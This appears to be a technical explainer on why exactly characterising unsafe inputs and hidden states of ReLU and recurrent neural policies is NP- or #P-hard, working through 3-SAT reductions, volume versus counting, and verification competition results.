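# Why unsafe hidden states of neural policies cannot be characterised exactly at scale

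## What a verifier can be asked about a policy and its hidden state

Neural network verification means trying to prove how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. One kind of network that people want to verify is a policy, which maps what an agent observes to an action, for example a robot's distance readings to "forward", "left" or "right". When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, the current observation may not be enough to act on. Designers then use a recurrent policy, which carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next as a summary of past observations and actions.

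The same observation can therefore lead to a safe action after one history and to a collision after another. Ideally a verifier would return every hidden state from which the policy takes an unsafe action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) argues that this is intractable even if the verifier knows which hidden states can occur, because the task contains counting problems that are already intractable for networks with no memory. How much that claim rules out depends on what we ask the verifier and on what "intractable" means.

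### Networks and safety properties

In a feedforward network, numbers pass once from input to output through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The most important such function in the verification literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny ReLU network as its running example. On the input (1, 0), its weighted sums are 5 and −1, the ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and a last weighted sum gives the output −5. A unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so it computes a linear function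 on the part of the input space that produces that pattern. Each such part is called a linear region.

A recurrent policy feeds part of its own computation back in. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the simplest version as

h_t = σ(W_x o_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b_h), y_t = W_y h_t + b_y.

Here o_t is the current observation, h_{t−1} the previous hidden state, σ a non-linear function such as the ReLU, and y_t the output that determines the action. The matrices W and vectors b hold the trained weights. In one of their test tasks, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles and sees only the cells next to its own, so anything it has learned about the rest of the grid must be stored in h.

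A safety property consists of a domain of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The domain is a small box of sensor readings around the nominal ones, to allow for noise, and the unsafe outputs are those that lead to "forward". Verifiers usually search for a violation, so "SAT" (satisfiable) means that an unsafe input exists, and "UNSAT" means that the property holds on the whole domain.

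### Four questions about one small network

Take the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and count an output above 1/2 as unsafe. At most one of the two units is on at any point, so f is simply the distance |x1 − x2|.

The decision question is whether the domain contains at least one unsafe point. It does, since f(1, 0) = 1. One unsafe point is enough to prove a "yes", but proving a "no" requires an argument that covers the entire square. For instance, if the property allowed every output up to 1, the answer would be "no" because two numbers between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1.

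Listing the unsafe regions means describing the unsafe set itself, which is the preimage of the unsafe outputs (the set of inputs that the network maps into them). The toy example has two such regions, one on each side of the diagonal x1 = x2. Where x1 > x2, the unsafe points satisfy x1 − x2 > 1/2 and fill a triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1/2). The other region is the mirror image of this triangle.

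The volume question is what fraction of the domain the unsafe set fills. Each triangle has two perpendicular sides of length 1/2, so its area is 1/8, and together the triangles cover 1/4 of the square.

The counting question needs a finite grid. Suppose the only inputs are the four corners of the square. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unsafe and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are safe, so the count is 2 of 4. The violation rate, which is the size of the unsafe set divided by the size of the domain, is 50 per cent on the corners and 25 per cent on the square.

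Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate by counting and treat the restriction to a grid as harmless, since computers store numbers to finite precision. This is reasonable for fine grids. If each side of the square has n equal steps, with n even, the toy's violation rate on the grid is 1/4 × (1 − 1/(n+1)²). At a step of 0.01, 2,550 of the 10,201 points are unsafe, or 25.0 per cent. (Their own running example has 8,951 unsafe points on a grid of the same size, or 87.7 per cent.) On a coarse grid, the violation rate need not be close to the rate over the whole square. This matters because hardness proofs for counting use inputs of 0 and 1, which are the corners and so form the coarsest possible grid.

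Small changes to the property can make the answers differ more. If only an output of exactly 1 is unsafe, the unsafe set shrinks to the two points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The answer to the decision question is still yes, but the volume is zero. If the unsafe outputs are instead those between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the square is unsafe but none of its corners are. A volume of zero therefore does not show that a policy is safe. Finding no unsafe point on a grid shows this only if the grid contains every input the policy can receive.

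### What the fuller answers are for

A decision verifier reports whether a network has any unsafe inputs, but not how many. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a standard benchmark, consists of 45 small networks, and one widely used safety property fails on 34 of them. For each of the 34, a decision verifier returns the same verdict and a single counterexample. For one of these networks, Marzari and colleagues estimated, with 99 per cent confidence, that at least 2.35 per cent of the domain is unsafe.

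They propose to rank networks by such rates and deploy the safest. Their estimates were not precise enough for that here, because all 34 of their confidence intervals contain the range from 2.35 to 2.50 per cent and so do not separate any two of the networks. They also interpret the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action, which holds if inputs arrive uniformly at random from the domain. An aircraft meeting other traffic or a robot moving through a building does not receive inputs that way.

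Other uses require the location of the unsafe set as well as its size. A shield, for example, is a mechanism that overrides the policy whenever the current input lies in a known unsafe region. Retraining can work from a sample of unsafe inputs, but with a list of regions the developer can see where to collect more data. Marzari and colleagues add two more uses in their survey, designing recovery behaviour and assessing how severe the remaining risk is.

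### NP, #P and reductions

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size n. For a network, n might be the total number of inputs, units and weights. Theorists count polynomial growth, like n² or n³, as efficient and exponential growth, like 2ⁿ, as inefficient. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, admits that this line is crude, since an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but such algorithms rarely turn up. The number of corners in the toy grows exponentially with its dimension. A square has 4 corners, a ten-dimensional cube has 1,024, and a cube in 64 dimensions, a modest size for a hidden state, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, too many for a verifier to check one by one.

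P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP, which stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. The decision question on a grid belongs to NP because anyone can run a candidate point through the network and look at the output. Satisfiability, the problem of whether a logic formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables, also belongs to NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they do.

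A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B then yields a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a verification problem is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into it, not the reverse.

The toy contains a small example. The formula is "exactly one of x1 and x2 is true", with true written as 1 and false as 0. On the four corners, f exceeds 1/2 exactly where the formula is true, so deciding whether the network has an unsafe corner also decides whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. The translation also preserves the number of solutions, which is two in each case, as a parsimonious reduction must. A single formula doesn't prove hardness, which would require a procedure that turns every formula into a network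 of reasonable size.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Satisfiability is the classic example. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting a formula's satisfying assignments instead of deciding whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any logic formula, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count shows whether there are any, and it can be much harder. For example, given a list of which candidates suit which jobs, a fast algorithm can decide whether everyone can have a suitable job at once, but counting the ways to do it is #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the unsafe inputs of a feedforward network is also #P-complete.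 If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any of these #P-complete problems exactly.

These theorems concern methods that must work for every network in an unlimited family, so they don't show that any single network is hard. Worst-case running time, the maximum over all inputs of a given size, defines these classes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that complexity is a property of problems understood as infinite sets of instances. The volume of a single network's unsafe set is a fixed number, so a program that prints "1/4" immediately gives the correct volume for the toy. The theorems imply that the running time of any exact method will outgrow every polynomial on some members of the family.

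Marzari and Marchesini go further than this. From their hardness theorem for recurrent policies, they conclude that an exact answer is computationally infeasible "for any non-trivial RNN-based RL policy" (RNN for recurrent neural network, RL for reinforcement learning). Their own experiments are evidence against this, because the method they use as an exact baseline finished in under four minutes on a policy with four numbers in its hidden state and in under 18 minutes on one with eight. It ran out of time on one with twelve. Such growth in running time is to be expected given the theorem, but the theorem alone does not imply it for these particular policies.

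Aaronson grants that a problem can be hard in the worst case and still have excellent methods for most of the instances that arise in practice. He defends complexity theory on the grounds that, given a hardness result, people who claim an exception have to explain where it comes from. Anyone who promises fast exact counts for all trained policies must hold either that a famous conjecture is false or that training produces networks with some structure that the hard instances lack. The second could be true, but it needs separate evidence.

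### The hidden state as an input

All of this theory started with feedforward networks, which have no hidden state. It applies to recurrent policies because of a simple step on which Marzari and Marchesini rest their theorem. Fix the current observation at some value o. In the update formula, W_x o + b_h is then a constant vector, c for short, and the output depends on the previous hidden state h alone:

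f(h) = W_y σ(W_h h + c) + b_y.

This is a feedforward network with one hidden layer and input h. If σ is the ReLU, it is an ordinary ReLU network. The same four questions can be asked about hidden states instead of inputs: is any hidden state unsafe, how many on a grid are unsafe, how much of the space do the unsafe ones fill, and which regions do they form?

The toy policy fits this pattern. Its hidden state is a pair (h1, h2) in the unit square, W_h has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), c is zero, and the output is the sum of the two units. Then f(h) = |h1 − h2|, and the policy is unsafe whenever h1 and h2 differ by more than 1/2. The set of unsafe hidden states depends on the observation. If another observation makes c equal to (−1/2, −1/2), the output never exceeds 1/2, so no hidden state in the square is unsafe.

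If hard feedforward instances reappear as single steps of recurrent policies, then measuring unsafe hidden states exactly is also hard for recurrent policies, because a method that did so quickly for every recurrent policy would do the same for those feedforward instances. Verification tools for feedforward networks can also be applied to recurrent policies, though sometimes only after changes. Many recurrent policies, including the ones in Marzari and Marchesini's experiments, use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which multiplies signals together and replaces the ReLU with smooth S-shaped functions. With the observation fixed, a GRU step is still a function of h alone, but it is not piecewise linear, so a tool built for ReLU networks cannot handle it without modification.

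The step also treats every point of the square as a hidden state the policy might have, but real histories may produce far fewer. Suppose that in the toy example every possible history leaves h1 and h2 within 0.3 of each other. A quarter of the square is still unsafe, but the agent never reaches that part, so a verifier that reports (1, 0) as a counterexample raises a false alarm. Marzari and Marchesini therefore ask only about feasible hidden states, which are those that some real history of interaction can produce in the trained policy. The weights in the formula for f(h) are not enough to determine which states are feasible, because that also depends on the environment.

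## Finding one unsafe input: a logic formula written as a network

The decision question is the least demanding of the four, because a single unsafe point settles it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove in *Reluplex* that even this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The paper presents a verifier that could handle networks with 300 ReLUs when other dedicated tools managed 10 to 20. The proof, in an appendix, reduces 3-SAT to the decision question. 3-SAT is an NP-complete version of satisfiability in which a formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of three literals joined by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation.

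### From clauses to ReLUs

The translation again writes true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces each logical operation with a small piece of network, or gadget. The gadget for "not x" computes 1 − x. The gadget for a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so y = 0. If one, two or three literals are 1, the ReLU receives 0, −1 or −2 respectively and outputs 0, so y = 1. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals would give y = 3 and could make up for two false clauses.

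To represent "and", the network adds up the clause outputs. With m clauses, the total is m exactly when every clause is true, so the property defines an output of m as unsafe.

Take the formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3). Its two clauses become

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3),
y2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x1) − (1 − x2) − x3) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1),

and the output is y = y1 + y2.

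| x1 x2 x3 | y1 | y2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output is 2 on the six assignments that satisfy the formula. It is 1 on 000, which makes the clause "x1 or x2 or x3" false, and on 110, which makes the other clause false. A verifier that can determine whether any corner of the cube has output 2 can therefore determine whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. The construction works for any formula and needs one ReLU per clause, so the network is about as large as the formula. Satisfying assignments and unsafe corners also match one to one, so counting the unsafe corners also counts the satisfying assignments.

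### Keeping the inputs at 0 and 1

So far the inputs can only be 0 or 1. Verifiers usually allow each input to be any real number between 0 and 1, and the translation fails on that domain. If every variable is 1/2, every negated variable is also 1/2, so the literals of each clause sum to 3/2, each clause ReLU gives 0, and each clause outputs 1. The network therefore reaches m for every formula, satisfiable or not.

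To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added a gadget for each input x that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this confines x to within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show that it doesn't in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of their *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). At x = 2ε the gadget outputs 0, which is allowed, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. This includes the input with 1/2 everywhere, so the original construction would classify unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable.

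The repair is small. The gadget ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring an output of exactly zero leaves only the corners. (Katz and colleagues fixed their gadget in a later version of the paper, in a different way.)

Sälzer and Lange then pack the whole construction into one hidden layer with one output. For the two-clause formula, their recipe gives

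g(x) = |x1 − 1/2| + |x2 − 1/2| + |x3 − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1),

where each absolute value stands for two ReLUs, eight in all. The three distances add up to 3/2 at the corners and to less everywhere else in the cube, and at a corner each false clause subtracts 1. Hence g reaches 3/2 at the six satisfying corners and nowhere else. At 000 and 110 it is 1/2. If the property declares an output of 3/2 unsafe, the network has an unsafe input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, with no need to restrict the inputs to a grid.

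### Why the problem is in NP

This proves that the decision question is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Showing that it also belongs to NP requires a quickly checkable certificate for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the unsafe input itself as the certificate, which is enough when inputs lie on a grid. Sälzer and Lange point out that on a continuous domain, this argument doesn't rule out networks whose unsafe inputs all have too many digits to read in polynomial time.

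Their own proof uses a different certificate, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the on or off condition for each unit, the limits of the domain and the condition that the output is unsafe are all linear inequalities in the inputs. Checking whether some input meets all these conditions is therefore a linear program, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

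In the example, one can guess that x1 and x2 lie below 1/2, x3 lies above it, and both clause ReLUs are off. Then g(x) = 1/2 − x1 − x2 + x3. The linear program has to find a point where g(x) = 3/2, subject to x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ 1. One such point is (0, 0, 1). The missing bound on digits also follows, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has one that can be written with polynomially many digits. So the certificate of Katz and colleagues works, although their argument for it was incomplete.

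Checking a guessed on/off pattern is fast, but each added ReLU doubles the number of patterns to try. Eight ReLUs have 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and 300 ReLUs have about 10⁹⁰. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a program can try every pattern, and Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is then solvable in polynomial time however large the rest of the network is.

### How small a hard network can be

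Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard under most of the obvious restrictions to simple networks. It is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, even if the property only sets limits on individual inputs and on the output. It is also NP-hard for deeper networks in which each unit has at most two incoming connections with non-zero weight. For any positive rational numbers c and d, it is NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d.

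With the observation fixed, one step of a recurrent ReLU policy is also a network with one hidden layer, with one ReLU per entry of the hidden state. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs, so a policy with a hidden state of that length can encode it by using only n entries of the incoming state. For the two-clause formula, eight entries are enough. Deciding whether a box of hidden states contains an unsafe one is therefore also NP-hard if every state in the box is allowed as an input.

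Sälzer and Lange infer that no practically relevant class of networks is likely to have a polynomial-time method, since real networks easily meet their conditions for hardness. This is fair for classes defined by depth, number of outputs or choice of weights. But each of these classes also contains easy members, such as a network in which almost all the weights are zero.

### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

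Nobody trains a policy to encode a logic formula, so the networks that people want to verify may be easier than the theorem's worst case. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm, Reluplex, to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably in practice, and they tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the networks in about four and a half days in total, with 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. This is slow, but 1.5 million is far fewer than the roughly 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations of 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing about a tenth of the ReLUs as on or off determined the state of all the others.

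Most of today's leading verifiers use a search method called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output over the whole domain, typically by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, and stops if the bound excludes every unsafe output. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by cutting the domain or by treating "on" and "off" separately for one ReLU, and bounds each part again. For example, in the part of the cube where all three inputs of g are at most 1/2, the ReLU of the second clause is off because x1 + x2 cannot exceed 1. Bounding each remaining term separately gives an output of at most 3/2, which does not exclude a violation. The verifier can then split on the ReLU of the clause "x1 or x2 or x3". Where it is on, the inputs cancel and g is exactly 1/2. Where it is off, the inputs sum to at least 1, and g equals 3/2 minus that sum, so it is at most 1/2. This one split lets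 the verifier discard the whole region around 000. Splitting until every ReLU is fixed would always give an exact answer, but Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that the number of pieces is exponential in the worst case, so the method is fast only when good bounds let it discard large regions early.

### What verifiers settle now

The best public evidence on how often this happens comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on a main track of 3,373 instances. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, the size of the image classifier VGG-16.

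| Tool | Instances solved | Share | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 998 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% | 1,007 | 544 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team based mainly at the University of Illinois. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Both tools combine bounds with branching on graphics processors. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a violation by following gradients, then tries to prove the property from bounds alone. It found 85 per cent as many violations as the winner but proved only 27 per cent as many properties. On these benchmarks, an unsafe input is usually easy to find if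 one exists, and most of the difficulty is in proving that none does.

A reported violation is also easier to check than a reported proof. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the input, and the organisers run it through the network. A tool that reports a proof supplies nothing comparable, and nobody knows a form of certificate that is always short for showing that no unsafe input exists. The organisers mention machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal. For now, they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's author knew the answer in advance. They counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN.

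Verification tools have improved a lot on ACAS Xu. The benchmark's 186 instances cover all ten original properties, including one on which Reluplex ran out of time. Three tools solved all 186 within a limit of just under two minutes per instance. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware rather than better algorithms.

A figure like 93.8 per cent depends heavily on which instances are in the competition. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. These small networks don't explain the high score, since α,β-CROWN must have solved at least 90 per cent of the rest as well. But the people who propose benchmarks also adjust their difficulty. The vision-transformer benchmark, for example, uses models that are shallower and narrower than usual so that verifiers can handle them, and leaves out images that were easy to settle. The selection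 also changes from year to year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a main track of 16 benchmarks, against 24 in 2026, so the overall percentages solved in the two years are not comparable.

Harder instances are easy to find, even among trained networks. One new benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be provably robust to small changes in the image. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of its 60,000 questions (5 per cent) open, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The share ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the networks. Widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent in one case and made no difference in another. The competition used 60 of these questions, including 18 that had timed out. The winner solved 38 of the 60, and PyRAT, which came third overall,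 solved 16.

### What the success shows

None of this contradicts the theorem, since a competition tests only finitely many networks of limited size. The same is true of a competition benchmark built from formulas, which has 100 networks. Each encodes a random 3-SAT formula with 2 to 100 variables in a single hidden layer of at most 700 ReLUs. The benchmark was proposed as a test for bugs, since the correct answers were known beforehand. Solving all 100 would be little evidence that a verifier could handle formulas with 10,000 variables.

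The results do show that trained networks of the tested sizes are often far easier to verify than the worst case. A plausible reason is that the verifier never has to split on a ReLU that stays on, or stays off, over the whole domain. The difficulty then depends on how many ReLUs can change state, which may be a small part of the total in a small region around one image or one sensor reading. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, supports this explanation. It rewrites an existing network so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. ReluSplitter reports that the same property is harder to verify on the rewritten network. The difficulty can therefore depend on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

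Aaronson asks for this sort of explanation from anyone who claims an exception to a hardness result. The explanation is still incomplete, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee many stable ReLUs, and a larger domain leaves fewer. Anyone relying on a verifier has to check that their instances are easy, usually by running it and seeing whether it finishes.

The competition is only a partial guide to hidden states. None of the networks in its main track is recurrent. Many of its benchmarks have either few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, or thousands that each vary very little, for example by 1/255 of a pixel's range. A hidden state can have dozens of entries, and if the values that occur are unknown, a verifier has to let every entry vary over its full range. The closest match among the trained networks is a set of safety certificates for control systems, whose properties must hold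 over the entire state space. Three tools solved all 12 instances, but these systems have only two to six state variables.

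## Counting unsafe inputs: the theorem of Marzari et al.

A decision verifier can stop at the first unsafe input it finds, but a counter must account for every point in the domain. Marzari and colleagues named the counting task #DNN-Verification, where DNN stands for deep neural network and # is read "sharp", as in #P. An instance consists of a network and a safety property, and the answer is the number of points in the domain with an unsafe output.

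Marzari et al. prove that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete. Membership in #P is easy to show, because running a grid point through the network is a polynomial-time check. Hardness is more difficult to show, and Marzari et al. point out that it does not follow from the NP-completeness of the decision problem. An ordinary reduction only has to preserve whether a solution exists. It could turn a formula with six satisfying assignments into a network with one unsafe point or a million, so counting the unsafe points would not give the number of assignments.

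### The proof

Marzari and colleagues start from Leslie Valiant's 1979 result that counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is #P-complete. They use the gadgets of Katz and colleagues to translate the formula into a network, restrict each input to 0 or 1, and define an output of m as unsafe, where m is the number of clauses.

Satisfying assignments and unsafe corners then match one to one. The earlier two-clause formula, (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3), gave six of each. The translation is therefore parsimonious, so a fast program for counting unsafe corners would also count satisfying assignments.

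### An earlier result for binary inputs

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) had proved much the same thing three years earlier in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, where they wanted to compare how hard it is to explain the decisions of different types of model. One of their problems, CountCompletions, takes a yes-or-no classifier whose inputs are all 0 or 1, fixes some of the inputs, and counts the ways of filling in the rest that lead to a "yes". Their example is an imaginary journal that rejects papers by machine and tells an author that it accepts only 1 in 20 papers that don't cite the journal. If "yes" means "unsafe" and all the inputs are free, the count is the number of unsafe corners.

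They prove that CountCompletions is #P-complete for ReLU networks, even those with a small, fixed number of layers. Their construction imitates logic gates. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", ReLU(x1 + … + xk − (k − 1)) computes "and" for k inputs, and "or" is a combination of these two. It therefore works for any logic circuit, whereas the gadgets of Katz and colleagues cover only formulas in 3-SAT form. Marzari and colleagues, who do not cite this paper, add the formulation in terms of safety properties, along with algorithms for exact and approximate counting.

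Barceló and colleagues also show that the hardness of counting depends on the type of model. Counting is easy for decision trees. If a tree over ten binary features reaches an unsafe leaf after testing three of them, that leaf covers 2⁷ = 128 inputs, and summing over all unsafe leaves gives the exact count. A designer who can store a policy as a decision tree of manageable size can therefore count its unsafe binary inputs exactly.

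For ReLU networks, by contrast, Barceló and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for every network, a count within a chosen percentage of the true one. The basic reason is that such an algorithm would have to return zero when the count is zero and a positive number otherwise, so it would also answer the decision question.

### What a perfect decision verifier could not do

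Suppose a decision verifier always returned the correct answer immediately. Complexity theorists call this an NP oracle. It would make the decision question trivial, but it is not obvious how to use it to count unsafe inputs.

With n binary inputs, the number of unsafe points lies between 0 and 2ⁿ, so binary search can find it with at most n + 1 questions of the form "are at least k points unsafe?" However, an NP oracle is not known to be able to answer these questions, since the natural certificate for a "yes" is a list of k unsafe points, and k can be exponentially large in n.

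A theorem by Seinosuke Toda is the main reason to think that no cleverer method exists. It concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP. A problem in NP asks whether some x passes a quick check. A problem on the second level asks whether there is an x such that every y passes the check, the third level adds another "there is", and so on. Barceló and colleagues study a second-level problem, which asks whether there is a set of at most k inputs whose current values fix the network's decision, whatever the other inputs are. They prove that this problem is complete for the second level, so it is probably harder than anything in NP.

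Toda proved that a polynomial-time program with a #P oracle, which returns exact counts, can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. A polynomial-time program with an NP oracle can solve only problems in the second level. If an NP oracle were enough for exact counting, the hierarchy would therefore shrink to its second level. Nobody has ruled this out, but most complexity theorists think it very unlikely.

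Better decision verifiers will therefore not make exact counting easy in general. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, any counting algorithm that calls a decision verifier will need more than polynomial time on some networks, even if each call takes no time.

### Grid points and volume

The proof by Marzari and colleagues covers only the corners of the cube. On the whole cube, their translation fails for the same reason as the original NP-hardness proof, which is that the input with 1/2 in every coordinate also has output m. They state that every input with output m consists of zeros and ones, but this is true only if the domain excludes all other inputs.

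A finer discretisation does not extend the proof to a range of values with the same network, although Marzari et al. suggest that it would. If each input may also be 1/2, the grid has 27 points and 19 of them are unsafe, whereas the formula has six satisfying assignments.

The network g of Sälzer and Lange solves the problem for counting. Its only unsafe inputs are the six satisfying corners, so any grid that includes the corners has exactly six unsafe points. With 101 values per input, six of the 1,030,301 grid points are unsafe. The same construction works for every 3-SAT formula, so counting unsafe inputs is #P-hard on fine grids too. The construction doesn't help with the volume question, because six isolated points have zero volume.

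The original network's unsafe set has positive volume, but that volume does not match the count. The clause "x1 or x2 or x3" outputs less than 1 wherever x1 + x2 + x3 < 1, which is a pyramid of volume 1/6 at the corner 000. The other clause excludes a pyramid of the same size at the corner 110, and the two do not overlap. The unsafe volume is therefore 1 − 2/6 = 2/3, while 6/8 of the corners are unsafe.

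No fixed factor converts the unsafe volume into the number of satisfying assignments. If "x1 or x2 or not x3" replaces the second clause, the formula still has six satisfying assignments, but the pyramids are at neighbouring corners and overlap, so the unsafe volume is 17/24. The mismatch is worst for the formula that contains all eight possible clauses on three variables. No assignment satisfies it, but the unsafe set is an octahedron of volume 1/6 around the centre of the cube.

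Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, study the probability that a network's output is unsafe when its input follows a given distribution. They infer from the theorem that this problem is #P-hard. The inference is sound for the problem as they define it, because their definition allows inputs that take only the values 0 and 1. It does not cover inputs drawn uniformly from a continuous box, as in their aircraft experiments, where the proof needs another step.

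### From volume back to the count

A translation that is not parsimonious can still carry hardness over if simple arithmetic recovers the original count. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses such a translation to prove that a global variant of CountCompletions is #P-complete for feedforward networks. When no input variable is fixed, this variant amounts to counting the ordered pairs of inputs on which the network gives the same verdict. If a network accepts 3 of 4 inputs, there are 3² + 1² = 10 such pairs, the same number as if it accepted 1 of 4. The proof therefore adds an input variable that makes the network accept at least half of all inputs, and solving a quadratic equation then gives the original count.

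For volume, rounding is enough. Put a steep ramp in front of each input of the formula's network:

r(x) = ReLU((x − 1/2 + d) / 2d) − ReLU((x − 1/2 − d) / 2d).

When x is below 1/2 − d, both ReLUs are off and r(x) = 0. When x is above 1/2 + d, both are on and their difference is exactly 1. In the band between these values, which has width 2d, r(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

If none of a point's n coordinates falls in the band, the ramps map the point to a corner of the cube, and the output is m exactly when that corner satisfies the formula. With sharp steps instead of ramps, each corner would account for 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so a formula with N satisfying assignments would have an unsafe volume of N/2ⁿ. The ramps can change this only at points with a coordinate in the band, and those points fill at most 2dn of the cube. If d is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ/(4n), the error is therefore less than half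 of 2⁻ⁿ, and multiplying the volume by 2ⁿ and rounding to the nearest whole number gives N.

In the two-clause example, n is 3, so d must be below 1/96. With d = 1/100, the ramp is ReLU(50x − 24.5) − ReLU(50x − 25.5) and the unsafe volume is about 0.735. Multiplying this by 8 gives 5.88, which rounds to 6.

The weights of the ramps grow like 2ⁿ, but writing down such a number takes only slightly more than n bits, so the translation still runs in polynomial time. A fast method for exact volumes would thus count the satisfying assignments of any 3-SAT formula, which makes the volume question #P-hard. (It is not #P-complete, because the answers to problems in #P are whole numbers.)

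Nobody would train a network with such large weights. For 64 inputs they need about 70 bits, while a standard double-precision number has 53 bits of precision. But counting unsafe inputs is also hard for networks with small weights, if the networks may be deep. The ramp ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2) doubles the distance of x from 1/2 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1, and a chain of slightly more than n such ramps has the same effect as one steep ramp. Both versions of the argument use more than one hidden layer, so neither carries over directly to a single step of the simplest recurrent policy, which has only one.

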